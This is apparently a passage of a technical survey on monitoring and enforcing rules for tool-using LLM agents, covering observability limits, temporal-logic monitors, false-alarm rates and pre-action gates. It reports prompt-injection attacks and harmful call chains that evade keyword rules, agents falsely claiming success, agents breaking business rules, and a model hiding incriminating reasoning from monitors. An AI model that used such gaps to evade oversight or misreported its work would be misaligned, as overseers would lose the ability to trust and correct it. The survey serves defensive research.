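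The simple form is too strict for agents whose model samples its output at random, because they may give different answers even when nothing in the input has changed. *PACE* (2026) compares probability distributions instead. If two contexts differ only in a secret, an observer should be able to tell the agent's outgoing messages apart by no more than a small amount δ. For the supplier page, this would mean

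| Pr(recommend A, given page 1) − Pr(recommend A, given page 2) | ≤ δ

and similarly for every other output. Estimating these probabilities takes many runs. *PACE* uses the condition as a yardstick and does not claim to meet it.

Removing some of a system's possible runs can also make it violate a hyperproperty it satisfied before, which cannot happen with a property of single runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit has only runs that were already possible in the original, but it leaks the secret every time. Someone who sees a run in which the secret is 1 and the output is 1 cannot tell which version produced it.

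One way to avoid comparing runs is to label data as it enters the system and pass the labels on to everything computed from it. A single run then shows which sources *may* have influenced an output. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that such labels support a non-dependence guarantee for agents' plans, provided developers label the sources correctly. A plan can also "endorse" untrusted data, which lets the data past the checks, and two attacks succeeded this way.

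### What a checker can see

A checker may also lack the information to decide whether a single finished run satisfies a property. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) gives the exact condition for when it can decide. Let f(z) be the truth value of a property on run z, and let q(z) be what the checker observes of that run, such as its log. An exact checker is a function h that gives the right answer from the observation alone, so that f(z) = h(q(z)) for every run. One exists if and only if the property has the same truth value on any two runs with the same observation.

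For the proof, suppose h exists and q(z) = q(z′). Then f(z) = h(q(z)) = h(q(z′)) = f(z′), so the two runs have the same truth value. Conversely, if runs with the same observation always have the same truth value, let h assign that value to the observation.

If nobody logs the partners' telephone approvals, two runs can have identical logs although a partner approved the attachment in only one of them. Any checker that reads only the log gives both runs the same verdict and is wrong about one of them. A more capable language model might guess right more often, but it would still be wrong about one of these two runs, so the firm needs to log the calls. The converse establishes only that h exists. Huang notes that it does not show anyone can compute it.

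What a checker observes depends on where it stands. Huang distinguishes three viewpoints:

| Viewpoint | When it judges | What it has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | At each decision | The text it has received and produced so far |
| A gate | After the agent proposes an action, before the action takes effect | The same text and the proposed action |
| A later assessor | After the run | The complete log, and sometimes records that the agent never saw |

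The assessor knows how the run turned out. Consider the rule that an agent must run a diagnostic after every repair. At the moment of the repair, neither the agent nor a gate can tell whether the run will comply, because the diagnostic still lies in the future. The assessor can simply look. (A gate can refuse an action, which an assessor cannot, but no refusal makes a diagnostic happen.)

Extra records can make the assessor's verdict harder to interpret. Four of the 20 telecom rules that Huang audited depend on benchmark data the agent never received about which fault each customer had. A violation of one of these rules shows that the agent missed a step the fault required, but not that the agent could have known the step was required.

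The assessor's view includes the other two views only if the log can be used to reconstruct what information the agent had at each step. If the log cuts long tool results short, the assessor cannot tell whether the agent ignored a warning in the missing part.

### The recorded state and the true state

Huang's main example is the telecom rule "never restore a line whose contract has ended". In one run from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, an agent looked up a suspended line and received a record with a contract end date of 31 January 2025. After the customer paid an overdue bill, the agent restored the line even though the contract had ended. The agent then handed the customer over to a human, and the benchmark scored the run as a success because it required only that handover.

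Huang writes the rule as

G ∀ℓ ( e(ℓ) → G ¬resume(ℓ) )

where resume(ℓ) means that the agent restores line ℓ, and e(ℓ) means that a record returned to the agent has shown an ended contract for ℓ. On a completed run this is equivalent to

G ∀ℓ ( resume(ℓ) → ¬O e(ℓ) )

The second version depends only on past events, so a gate can evaluate it when the agent proposes to restore a line, as long as the gate still has the earlier record.

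Both versions concern what the record showed. The company presumably cares whether the contract has *actually* ended, which Huang writes as e\*(ℓ). Replacing e with e\* gives a different rule, and an agent can break either one while obeying the other:

| Run | Rule about the record | Rule about the contract |
|---|---|---|
| The agent restores an expired line without looking it up | Satisfied | Violated |
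| The agent restores a line that an outdated record shows as expired, although the customer renewed that morning | Violated | Satisfied |

In the first case, an agent even benefits from not reading the line's record. A companion rule, also on Huang's list, removes that benefit by requiring the agent to read the record before restoring the line, but the record may still be outdated. Two runs can have the same log and different true contracts, so by Huang's result no checker limited to the log can decide the rule about the contract exactly. The agent and the gate cannot do so either, because they have no more information about the true contract than the assessor does. The company can have the gate query the billing system at the moment of restoration, but the verdict then depends on the billing system being up to date.

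The approval rule has the same gap. The event approve(r,h) may record only that someone clicked "approve" from a partner's account, and that person may have been an assistant who knew the password.

### Meaning and intent

A log can record every event accurately without showing whether an agent misled somebody. If it records only that the agent answered a customer, it will be the same whether or not the answer was honest. Including the text of the answer helps, but someone then has to judge what the text conveys, and the same sentence may mislead one customer but not another who already knows the background. Barke and Murali doubt that every harm can be formally specified. Their example is generating graphic images, because what counts as graphic depends on the culture.

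Omissions are particularly hard to catch. Huang considers an agent that has been given true facts selected to mislead it. Suppose a supplier's file contains five genuine good reviews but omits two safety recalls. Every fact the agent uses is correct, every rule about events holds, and a check that the agent's reasons support its decision may also pass. If the firm anticipates this problem, it can require the agent to search a named recall database before recommending a supplier. A program can check that the agent did so, but this requirement covers only recalls.

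Intent is also hard to settle from a single run. In another τ²-bench run, an agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 GB of data and told the customer that plenty was left. It then sold the customer a 1 GB top-up for $2, although a top-up was justified only if the data had run out. The agent had followed the rules on top-up size and on checking price and usage first. Huang adds a second layer of logic that tracks which premises still stand in the agent's recorded context, and it flags this sale because the agent's own readings contradict the sale's premise. But it "makes no claim about the model's internal beliefs". The agent may have lost track of the reading or been trying to make a sale, and the recorded events fit both explanations.

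This limit also affects security rules for agents. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) requires that an agent's decision depend only on the "task-relevant content" of untrusted data. This is more practical than complete independence, since an agent that pays invoices has to read them, but somebody must decide which content is relevant. A new bank account number on an invoice is relevant if the supplier has changed banks and an attack if a fraudster wrote it, and the invoice can read the same in both cases. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorizing agents' tool calls, does not cover inferring intent or labelling arbitrary content. The application has to classify its sources instead, and even a retrieval tool that it rightly trusts can return text written by an attacker.

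## How monitors work and how much they detect

Even when a run is enough to determine whether an agent kept a rule, a monitor has to receive the right events, recognise them and apply the rule correctly. Errors at any of these steps lead to missed violations or false alarms, and recent measurements show that both are common.

### From a tool call to an alarm

A monitor for the approval rule would work in five steps:

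1. The firm instruments the agent, which means attaching code that reports each tool call and its result.
2. An adapter converts each report into a typed event. A call to the mail tool with a recipient, a subject line, a message and a file becomes send(r,h), and the adapter discards the subject line and the message.
3. The monitor updates its state, which for this rule is the set of approved pairs (r,h). An approve(r,h) event adds a pair to the set.
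4. The monitor returns a verdict. If a send(r,h) event arrives and the pair is not in the set, the verdict is "violated". Otherwise it stays undecided.
5. A separate policy determines what follows from the verdict, such as an entry in a log or a message to the security team.

Some agent frameworks provide hooks for the first step. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) uses hooks that Google's Agent Development Kit runs before and after each tool call. In its demonstration, a weather agent passes greetings and farewells to two other agents. One rule requires the first call after a transfer to the greeting agent to produce the greeting, and the second to return control to the weather agent. In ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three agents, the monitor found no violations. In ten more runs with a small Llama 3.2 model in the greeting and farewell agents, some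 runs broke the rules, and the monitor flagged the faulty sequences.

The second step can discard information the rule needs. In one of Ferrando's tests, an agent needed approval for each incident before sending a report about it. The agent made eight reporting requests, six of them unsafe. A monitor that received the incident identifiers judged all eight correctly. Without the identifiers, the monitor treated an approval for one incident as covering a report about another. When it received events only from the reporting tool, it had no record of any approval and rejected both safe requests.

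Discarding events can also change a time limit that the monitor counts in events. If an approval must be at most six events old, dropping harmless searches from the stream makes an old approval look recent.

### Attempted and completed actions

A tool call can produce two events, one when the agent requests the action and one when the action succeeds. Ferrando's monitor for an incident-response agent checks that the agent has a person's approval and a recent checkpoint (a saved state to return to) before it repairs a live system. The monitor counts approvals and checkpoints only once they have succeeded, since a failed checkpoint leaves no saved state to return to. It counts a repair as soon as the agent requests it, because a verdict after the repair would be too late to prevent it.

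The difference also matters when a request is refused. Suppose the agent tries to send the draft to the bank without approval and the mail server refuses. The agent has permanently violated the rule "never request an unapproved send", but not the rule "no unapproved attachment leaves the firm". The firm may want to know both facts, but if it used the first verdict to decide on later requests, the server would refuse even approved ones.

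Ferrando therefore keeps the record of past violations separate from the decision about whether the current request is permitted. Clearing the monitor's state after each refusal would be unsafe, because it could erase approvals and revocations that still matter.

Sometimes a log shows that the agent attempted an action but not whether it succeeded. If the connection drops just after the agent calls the mail tool, the firm has to check the mail server to find out whether the attachment was sent.

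### Rules, temporal logic and language models

Monitors differ mainly in how much of the run they read and in how they reach a verdict.

| Kind of monitor | What it reads | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rule monitor | The current call, sometimes with a few stored facts | Misses harm that depends on earlier events; flags legitimate actions that look like harmful ones |
| Temporal-logic monitor | The sequence of typed events | Gives wrong verdicts when events are missing or mislabelled |
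| Language-model monitor | The text of the run, including messages and tool results | Loses track of long sequences and many rules; gives too much weight to confident wording |

Rule monitors run very quickly. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes one that took a median of 7 microseconds per trace, compared with 3.6 seconds for the agent's own language model. But the monitor's checks on the form of each tool call missed calls that were well formed but wrong. When the researchers corrupted 374 runs with such calls, these checks fired on 3.2% of them, compared with 3.5% of the same tasks without the corruption. The monitor also cannot catch an agent that invents a result without calling any tool, since there is no tool output to compare with the claim.

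Temporal-logic monitors can take the earlier events into account. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, divide the work between a labeller, which may be a language model, and a program called TRAC. The labeller decides which basic conditions hold at each step. TRAC then rewrites the formula so that it states what the rest of the run must satisfy. Their example of a rule is that every valid invoice must eventually be paid, or G ( invoice → F paid ):

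| Event | What the rest of the run must satisfy |
|---|---|
| None yet | G ( invoice → F paid ) |
| An invoice arrives | F paid ∧ G ( invoice → F paid ) |
| An unrelated message arrives | F paid ∧ G ( invoice → F paid ) |
| The agent pays | G ( invoice → F paid ) |

If the formula ever reduces to "false", the agent has violated the rule. This simple version does not distinguish between invoices, so a single payment would settle two of them. Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied" are always correct if the labels are perfect. In practice the labeller makes mistakes, which the proof doesn't cover.

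Alamdari and colleagues also compared this arrangement with language models that read the whole log and judge it directly. The judges were less accurate when related events were further apart and when there were more rules and basic conditions. When TRAC handled the temporal reasoning, even small models used as labellers matched or beat the strongest models used as judges. The tests used simulated environments for logistics, cooking and school science, and took the correct answers from TRAC itself, run with perfect labels. The tests therefore measure how well each method applies a given formula, but not whether the formula captures what its author meant.

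An agent's claims about its own work can also mislead language-model judges. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies "false success", where an agent claims to have finished a task but has not. On τ²-bench, judges were more likely to rate a run as completed if the agent had said it succeeded, whether or not it actually had. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, a simple classifier based on word frequencies found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms.

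Error rates for language-model monitors vary widely with the task. *AgentForesight* (2026) tests whether models can watch a run in progress and raise an alarm when it starts to go wrong. GPT-4.1 raised false alarms on 86% of safe runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 69% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 43%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for this task raised them on 2.4%. *StepShield* (2026) tests whether monitors can detect agents that go rogue. A language-model judge caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones, while a set of pattern rules caught 86% and flagged 78%.

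Different kinds of monitor miss different things, so a firm can combine them. Ferrando combined a temporal monitor, which checked approvals and checkpoints, with a program that checked where each report was being sent and whether its text contained secrets. In constructed scenarios with six unsafe requests and 28 safe ones, each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, but together they stopped all six. No configuration blocked a safe request.

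### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how many attacks a small set of general temporal rules can detect. They replayed recorded runs from existing benchmarks, without running any agents themselves, and checked the runs against formulas in metric first-order temporal logic. This logic adds limits on elapsed time to the kind of formula used for the approval rule.

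Most of the recordings came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out banking, travel and office tasks. In its attacked runs, something the agent reads, such as an email, contains planted instructions to do a different task. A second collection, STAC, has 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful step.

The five rules have the same form. Each requires an approval before one class of risky action: destroying data, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration. The first is

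G ∀a ( destructive(a) → O approved(a) )

The researchers produced the events by matching keywords in tool names. For example, a name containing "delete" counted as destructive and one containing "confirm" as an approval. In one STAC attack chain, the agent searched a database, read a record, called a tool named confirm_for_deletion and then deleted the record. The monitor raised no alarm because it counted the third call as an approval, although the tool's name does not show that any person agreed to the deletion.

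| Recorded runs | Runs flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Attack chains in STAC | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Benign runs in AgentDojo | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

These AgentDojo figures come from recordings of GPT-4o with no defence in place. Across recordings of 22 models, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of benign runs. For GPT-4o, they flagged 29.3% of benign runs, but the sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is 22.0% to 37.8%.

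The monitoring software itself seems reliable. Kekatos and colleagues ran the STAC check with an existing monitor, MonPoly, then repeated it with a version whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof and with a separately developed monitor. All three reported 347 violations. But they all read the same event stream, so their agreement is not evidence that the events or the rules were right.

The rules flagged far more runs in some AgentDojo task areas than in others, whether or not the runs involved an attack. In banking, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs, compared with 16.5% and 11.1% in travel. Banking agents make payments both when they are under attack and when they are doing their job, so a rule that fires on unapproved payments fires on most of their runs.

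The alarm often came early enough to be useful. In the successful GPT-4o attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. Early alarms had a median lead of one tool call. Some may have been coincidental, because a rule that reacts to any payment or outgoing message can fire on a legitimate step that happens to precede the attack.

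### Why the approval condition did nothing

None of the 6,899 AgentDojo recordings contained an approval, so the condition "a person approved this earlier" was always false and each rule flagged every action of the type it covered. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. The recordings also had no timestamps, so the researchers could not use them to test rules such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old". They tested such rules on logs they wrote themselves, which shows that the monitor can apply a time limit but not that these rules catch attacks.

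In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, so no one can approve an action later, and better parsing would not have recovered the approvals. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench has about seven user messages per run, and in 52.5% of its 1,980 recordings the user explicitly gave permission before the agent changed anything. However, Kekatos and colleagues could not measure detection on τ-bench because its recordings contain no labelled attacks.

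In AgentDojo's recordings of banking tasks, an earlier lookup often shows whom the customer has paid before. A narrower rule can therefore raise an alarm only when a payment goes to someone who has not appeared in such data. It raised alarms on 24.0% of benign banking runs, compared with 44.0% for the general payment rule alone, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. An attacker who can plant text that looks like account data can defeat a simple version of this check.

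Mistakes in labelling events also affected the results. At first, the list of approval keywords included "ack", for "acknowledge". This matched the last three letters of "Slack", so every call to a tool such as invite_user_to_slack counted as an approval and suppressed all later alarms in that run. Correcting this and a related error with read-only tools raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. The keyword method gave the same label as hand labelling for 47 of 54 tools. Using the hand labels would have raised detection to 79.9%, but also raised the share of benign runs flagged to 43.9%.

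Rules about actions cannot detect some kinds of harm. Many runs in R-Judge, a third collection, are unsafe because of what the agent says, such as bad advice or a breach of privacy. The five rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe runs in R-Judge and 16.3% of the safe ones.

### How many alarms are true

A detection rate of 70% does not mean that 70% of alarms are true. That share also depends on how common harmful runs are. If a fraction π of runs is harmful, and a monitor flags a fraction d of harmful runs and a fraction f of benign ones, then

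share of alarms that are true = πd / ( πd + (1 − π)f )

Suppose a firm applies the five rules to 10,000 runs, of which 1% are harmful. The rules would flag about 70 of the 100 harmful runs and about 2,900 of the 9,900 benign ones. About 2.4% of the alarms would be true, so the security team would examine about 42 alarms, on average, to find one harmful run. For half of the alarms to be true, the rules could flag at most about 0.7% of benign runs.

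The same formula can compare monitors at different rates of harm. *StepShield* does the calculation for its test set, in which 8.1% of runs are rogue. The table extends the calculation to the five rules and to a rate of 1%.

| Monitor | Harmful runs flagged | Benign runs flagged | True alarms if 8.1% of runs are harmful | True alarms if 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five general rules, Kekatos and colleagues | 70.1% | 29.3% | 17% | 2.4% |
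| Pattern rules, *StepShield* | 86% | 78% | 9% | 1.1% |
| Language-model judge, *StepShield* | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% | 15% |

The two studies used different runs, so their monitors cannot be ranked from the table. The table shows how quickly the share of alarms that are false grows as harmful runs become rarer. When 1% of runs are harmful, most alarms are false even for a judge that flags only about one benign run in 18.

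For this reason, a high share of correct alarms in a test may be a poor predictor of the share in deployment. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that 97% to 99% of its detector's flags were correct, but 144 of the 165 runs in that test had failed. The paper warns that most flags would be false at realistic failure rates, and recommends setting the alarm threshold by the number of alerts that staff can handle. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms from mainstream safety monitors were for safe runs. Those figures also depend on the mix of safe and unsafe runs in the test data.

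A monitor that judges every step is more likely to raise a false alarm in a longer run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the risk of a false alarm as the probability that a monitor raises an alarm at *any* step of a safe run. If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

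### Scoring how far an agent complied

A monitor can also measure how much of a procedure an agent followed. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, give each rule in a procedure a weight and score a run by

C = 1 − ( total weight of the violated rules / total weight of all rules )

A run that violates none of the rules scores 1. If a procedure has three rules with weights 2, 1 and 1, a run that breaks only the first scores 0.5. Since people choose the weights, a high score does not guarantee that the agent obeyed the rule that matters most.

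Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure, such as working through a list and treating odd and even numbers differently. Without any enforcement, average scores ranged from 0.596 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.909 for Qwen3.5-397B. Every model did worst on the overall order of its tool calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, passed 95% of the checks on how often it called each tool but only 15% of those on overall order.

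A model's compliance often didn't match its accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the right answer in 94% of runs with an average compliance score of 0.735, whereas Qwen3-Next-80B had a score of 0.874 but was right in only 43%. Checking only final answers would therefore have missed many of the procedural violations. The tools in these experiments did simple arithmetic under names like "tool_a", so it's unclear how similar the scores would be with real tools, which can fail or return ambiguous results.

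In a second experiment, agents had to find functions and classes in public code repositories. One rule required every name, file path and number in the answer to appear in an earlier tool result. Under the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in about half of its runs but never satisfied the rule in those runs, which suggests it answered from memory. An agent that refuses to answer also satisfies the rule, because it mentions nothing. A language model that judged the same runs considered 6.4% of the answers supported by the evidence, whereas 20.9% satisfied the rule.

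### Monitoring in deployment

AI companies now monitor agents on a large scale. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour, and no real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity. That is fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 runs, few enough for people to review.

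OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, states that the company now also monitors for signs of misalignment in all the tool-using work the model does for outside customers. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI counts this as evidence of better alignment, although a model whose misbehaviour was harder to detect would also receive fewer flags. OpenAI's monitors read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, but the company found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

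### What silence shows

A correctly working monitor that raises no alarm has found no violation of its rules in the events it has received so far. The agent may still have broken a rule that the monitor does not check, or acted through a tool that produces no event. Many of the STAC attacks that the five rules missed ended in actions outside the five classes, such as a change to a calendar. The monitor may also have stopped receiving events. Ferrando's system marks a monitor as out of step when it misses events, so that nobody mistakes the gap for good behaviour.

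If a monitor's error rates are known, the absence of an alarm is some evidence that a run is harmless. In the example of 10,000 runs, the five rules raise no alarm on about 7,030, of which about 30 are harmful. A run that raises no alarm therefore has about a 0.4% chance of being harmful, compared with 1% before the check. This estimate assumes that harmful runs in deployment resemble the recorded attacks, but an attacker who knows the rules can choose an action they do not cover.

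It is hard to establish what share of violations most deployed monitors miss. IT Brief UK reports OpenAI's claim that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is good evidence about misbehaviour that employees notice, but it does not cover misbehaviour that both the employees and the monitor missed. A firm can estimate how much its monitor misses by planting violations, such as unapproved attachments sent to a test address, but the estimate covers only the kinds of violation that its testers think of.

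## How a rule is enforced before an action takes effect

If a monitor reports an unapproved attachment after the mail server has sent it, the firm learns about the leak but cannot undo it. To prevent the leak, the firm can put the same check between the agent and the mail tool, so that a call runs only if it passes the check. The monitor is then part of a gate, a component that every relevant tool call must go through and that can block the call.

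### What changes when a monitor becomes a gate

A gate separates the calls an agent proposes from the calls that take effect. Huang writes Prop(a) when the agent proposes action a and Exec(a) when the action executes. Let g(s,a) be 1 if the gate rejects action a, given the text s that the agent has received and produced so far, and 0 otherwise. On every run of the gated system,

G ∀a ( Exec(a) → g(s,a) = 0 )

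A call executes only if the gate has accepted it, provided that no relevant call can bypass the gate. The firm can then claim that violating calls do not execute, rather than only that it notices violations. This claim also requires g to detect every violation. The agent may still repeatedly propose unapproved sends.

A false alarm does more harm at a gate than in a monitor, because it stops legitimate work instead of taking a few minutes of an analyst's time. The five general rules that Kekatos and colleagues replayed flagged 29.3% of benign runs in AgentDojo. Used as a gate, they would have refused at least one call in each of those runs, and nobody could have approved the call, because the benchmark's users send only one message.

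### Which rules a gate can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, a paper from 2000, worked out what a mechanism can enforce if it watches a program's steps and halts the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism knows only the steps so far. It follows that any rule it enforces must meet three conditions:

1. The rule judges each run on its own. This excludes hyperproperties, such as the requirement that an untrusted web page must not influence a recommendation.
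2. If a partial run breaks the rule, every continuation breaks it too. The program might stop at any moment, so the mechanism cannot let a bad beginning pass in the hope of a good ending.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after finitely many steps. Otherwise there would be no moment at which to halt.

Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, so a monitor that can only halt enforces only safety properties.

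Schneider describes these monitors as automata. His example is the rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read", and reading a file moves it to the state "file read". The second state has no transition for sending, so the mechanism halts the program if it tries to send a message in that state. Basin et al. (2012) give access control based on past events as an example of a policy that halting can enforce, and the approval rule is this kind of access control.

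A gate cannot enforce some safety properties, such as the rule that an agent must answer each customer within 24 hours, because time passes even when the gate refuses calls. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. If the limit is a number of execution steps instead, halting the program does enforce it, since a halted program takes no more steps, but the customer still gets no answer.

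A monitor can also enforce a stricter rule that implies the one its owner wants. The strictest such rule, refusing every action, enforces any prohibition. A less extreme gate could keep a supplier's web page from influencing a recommendation by refusing every recommendation after the agent has read an untrusted page. However, it would also block recommendations that the page would not have changed.

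The later paper *Edit Automata* analyses monitors that can also suppress an action without ending the program, or insert actions of their own. These monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, such as the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a receipt. A monitor can hold back the payment until the agent asks to send the receipt, and then release both. If the agent never asks, no payment goes out, so no receipt is due. This method fails if the agent needs the payment's confirmation number to write the receipt, and tool-using agents often need the result of one call to make the next.

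### Turning a rule into a check on the call

Huang's telecom rule "never restore a line whose record shows an ended contract" can be restated so that it depends only on past events, which means a gate can enforce it. In one run, the agent restored an expired line after the customer paid a bill. A gate would have blocked this.

"Run a diagnostic after every repair" has no equivalent of this form. The agent breaks the rule by leaving something out, so there is no call to refuse. The company can get part of what it wants in other ways:

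| What the company does | What it can then rely on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a new repair until the agent has run a diagnostic on the last one | No two repairs without a diagnostic between them | The agent skips the diagnostic after its final repair |
| Refuses to let the agent finish while a diagnostic is missing | No run ends normally without the diagnostic | The run crashes or reaches its turn limit |
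| Has the gate run the diagnostic itself after each repair | The gate starts a diagnostic after every repair | The diagnostic fails, or needs information that only the agent has |

The first two replace the rule with a safety property, while the third uses the power to insert actions.

### Checking the call or the whole history

In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule consists of a trigger, a condition and a response. In one rule for an agent that can move money, the trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. The agent can then send $100 to the user's son Bob without interruption, but if it picks a Bob outside the family, it has to wait for confirmation. AgentSpec offers four responses: stopping the run, asking the user, making the model re-examine its plan, or carrying out an action specified in advance,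 such as running a diagnostic after a repair.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on an agent that controls a robot. With the rules in place, the agent carried out no hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, in any of ten categories. Without them, it had carried out up to 78.57% of the hazardous instructions in a category. The rules also lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards, so the result shows that the rules stop hazards known in advance. Rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote from a set of examples caught only 70.96% of hazardous cases.

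The results for a coding agent depend more on the person who decides whether flagged programs can run. The agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories, none of the agent's 58 programs contained the fault that the instruction asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91%, which fits the paper's claim of over 90%. Flagged programs were referred to the user for a decision. The researchers played the user and let 17% of the flagged programs run because they judged them harmless.

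Conditions like "the recipient is not a family member" concern only the current call. *VIGIL* checks a proposed call against everything the agent has done so far. It turns the rule, the recorded events and the proposed call into constraints for an SMT solver, a program that checks whether constraints on numbers, strings and other data can all hold at once. If they cannot, VIGIL refuses the call, and the solver identifies the events that conflict. In the dashboard-camera example, VIGIL can stop the agent at the step that uses the unvalidated motion estimate and report which validation is missing.

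VIGIL can refuse a call that breaks a prohibition or lacks a precondition. For duties to act later, it gives a verdict only when the run ends, as Schneider's result would lead one to expect. On 152 labelled runs, 89.6% of the violations it reported were real. If that rate held when VIGIL was used to block calls, about one refusal in ten would be a mistake. The figure measures detection and does not show what agents do after a refusal.

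### What the agent does after a refusal

Schneider's monitors halt the program, but most gates for language-model agents return an error message and let the agent carry on. An agent told only that its call was refused may not know what to do instead. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) found that such agents can keep attempting blocked calls and never finish the task.

One remedy is to intervene while the model is still writing the call. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, do this with a system called Agent-C:

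1. Agent-C reads the partly written call as a proposed tool and arguments.
2. If a rule depends on facts outside the trace, Agent-C looks them up, for example by checking who owns an order.
3. An SMT solver checks whether adding the call to the trace would break a rule.
4. If it would, Agent-C discards the call, or the part of it at fault, and has the model write it again, with a penalty that discourages the same violation.
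5. This continues until the model writes a compliant call or runs out of retries.

With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back and regenerate a single argument. Providers of closed models do not reveal the probability of every possible next token, so with those models Agent-C has to resample at a coarser level.

One of Agent-C's rules for an online shop lets the agent open an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer, and only if that customer owns the order. In a test with DynaGuard, which relies on a language model's judgement, a customer asked to return a camera and the agent disclosed the order's details without checking who was asking. Agent-C refuses the call that opens the order and steers the model towards identifying the customer first.

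Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. They report conformance with the rules and "utility", which counts only tasks the agent completed while following the rules.

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |

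The design guarantees the 100% conformance, since a call executes only if it passes the check. The rise in utility is more informative, because an agent that did nothing would also conform perfectly, but it is smaller than the rise in conformance. For GPT-5, conformance rose by 16.3 percentage points and utility by 4.5, so preventing a violation often did not lead to a completed task.

When MENTOR blocks a call, it also tells the agent what it can do next. In its running example, a manual for booking business trips requires the agent to check the distance before booking, forbids flights of under 500 km, and allows business class only if the agent has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. If the agent tries to book before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the call and advises it to check. If the agent then tries to book business class without an urgent reason, MENTOR blocks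 that call too and suggests permitted arguments.

To give this advice, MENTOR first uses three language-model agents to translate the manual into temporal logic and constraints on call arguments. Software then turns the temporal rules into a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines their results. The software marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule or makes a later breach unavoidable. Suppose the document agent must file a signed contract in a client's folder and may not add files to the folder after closing it. Closing the folder before filing the contract breaks neither rule at that moment, so a check that looks only at past events would allow it, but the agent could then no longer comply with both rules.

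The software also marks the calls that bring the agent closer to fulfilling its open duties. While any duty is open, it blocks the call that ends the run. An agent therefore cannot check the distance and then stop without booking anything, although it may still run out of turns.

Anand and colleagues report that small open-weight models with MENTOR complied more often than proprietary models without it, across three benchmarks covering eight domains. A language model still has to convert the task and some tool results into events, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong refusal. The researchers acknowledge that their translation process does not prove that the rules capture the manual.

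### Safe success

Conformance and task success can each be misleading on their own. The safe success rate combines them by counting only tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule. For n tasks, let Rᵢ be 1 if the agent completed task i and 0 otherwise, and let Vᵢ be 1 if it broke a rule on the way and 0 otherwise. Then

SR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ

SSR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ (1 − Vᵢ)

USR = SR − SSR

where SR is the success rate, SSR the safe success rate and USR the unsafe success rate.

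Suppose the document agent has 100 tasks. Without a gate, it completes 80, including 30 in which it makes an unapproved send. The firm then adds a gate that stops every unapproved send.

| Situation | Safe successes | Unsafe successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Gate; the agent gives up whenever it meets a refusal | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Gate; the agent obtains approval and finishes in 6 of the 30 cases | 56 | 0 | 44 |
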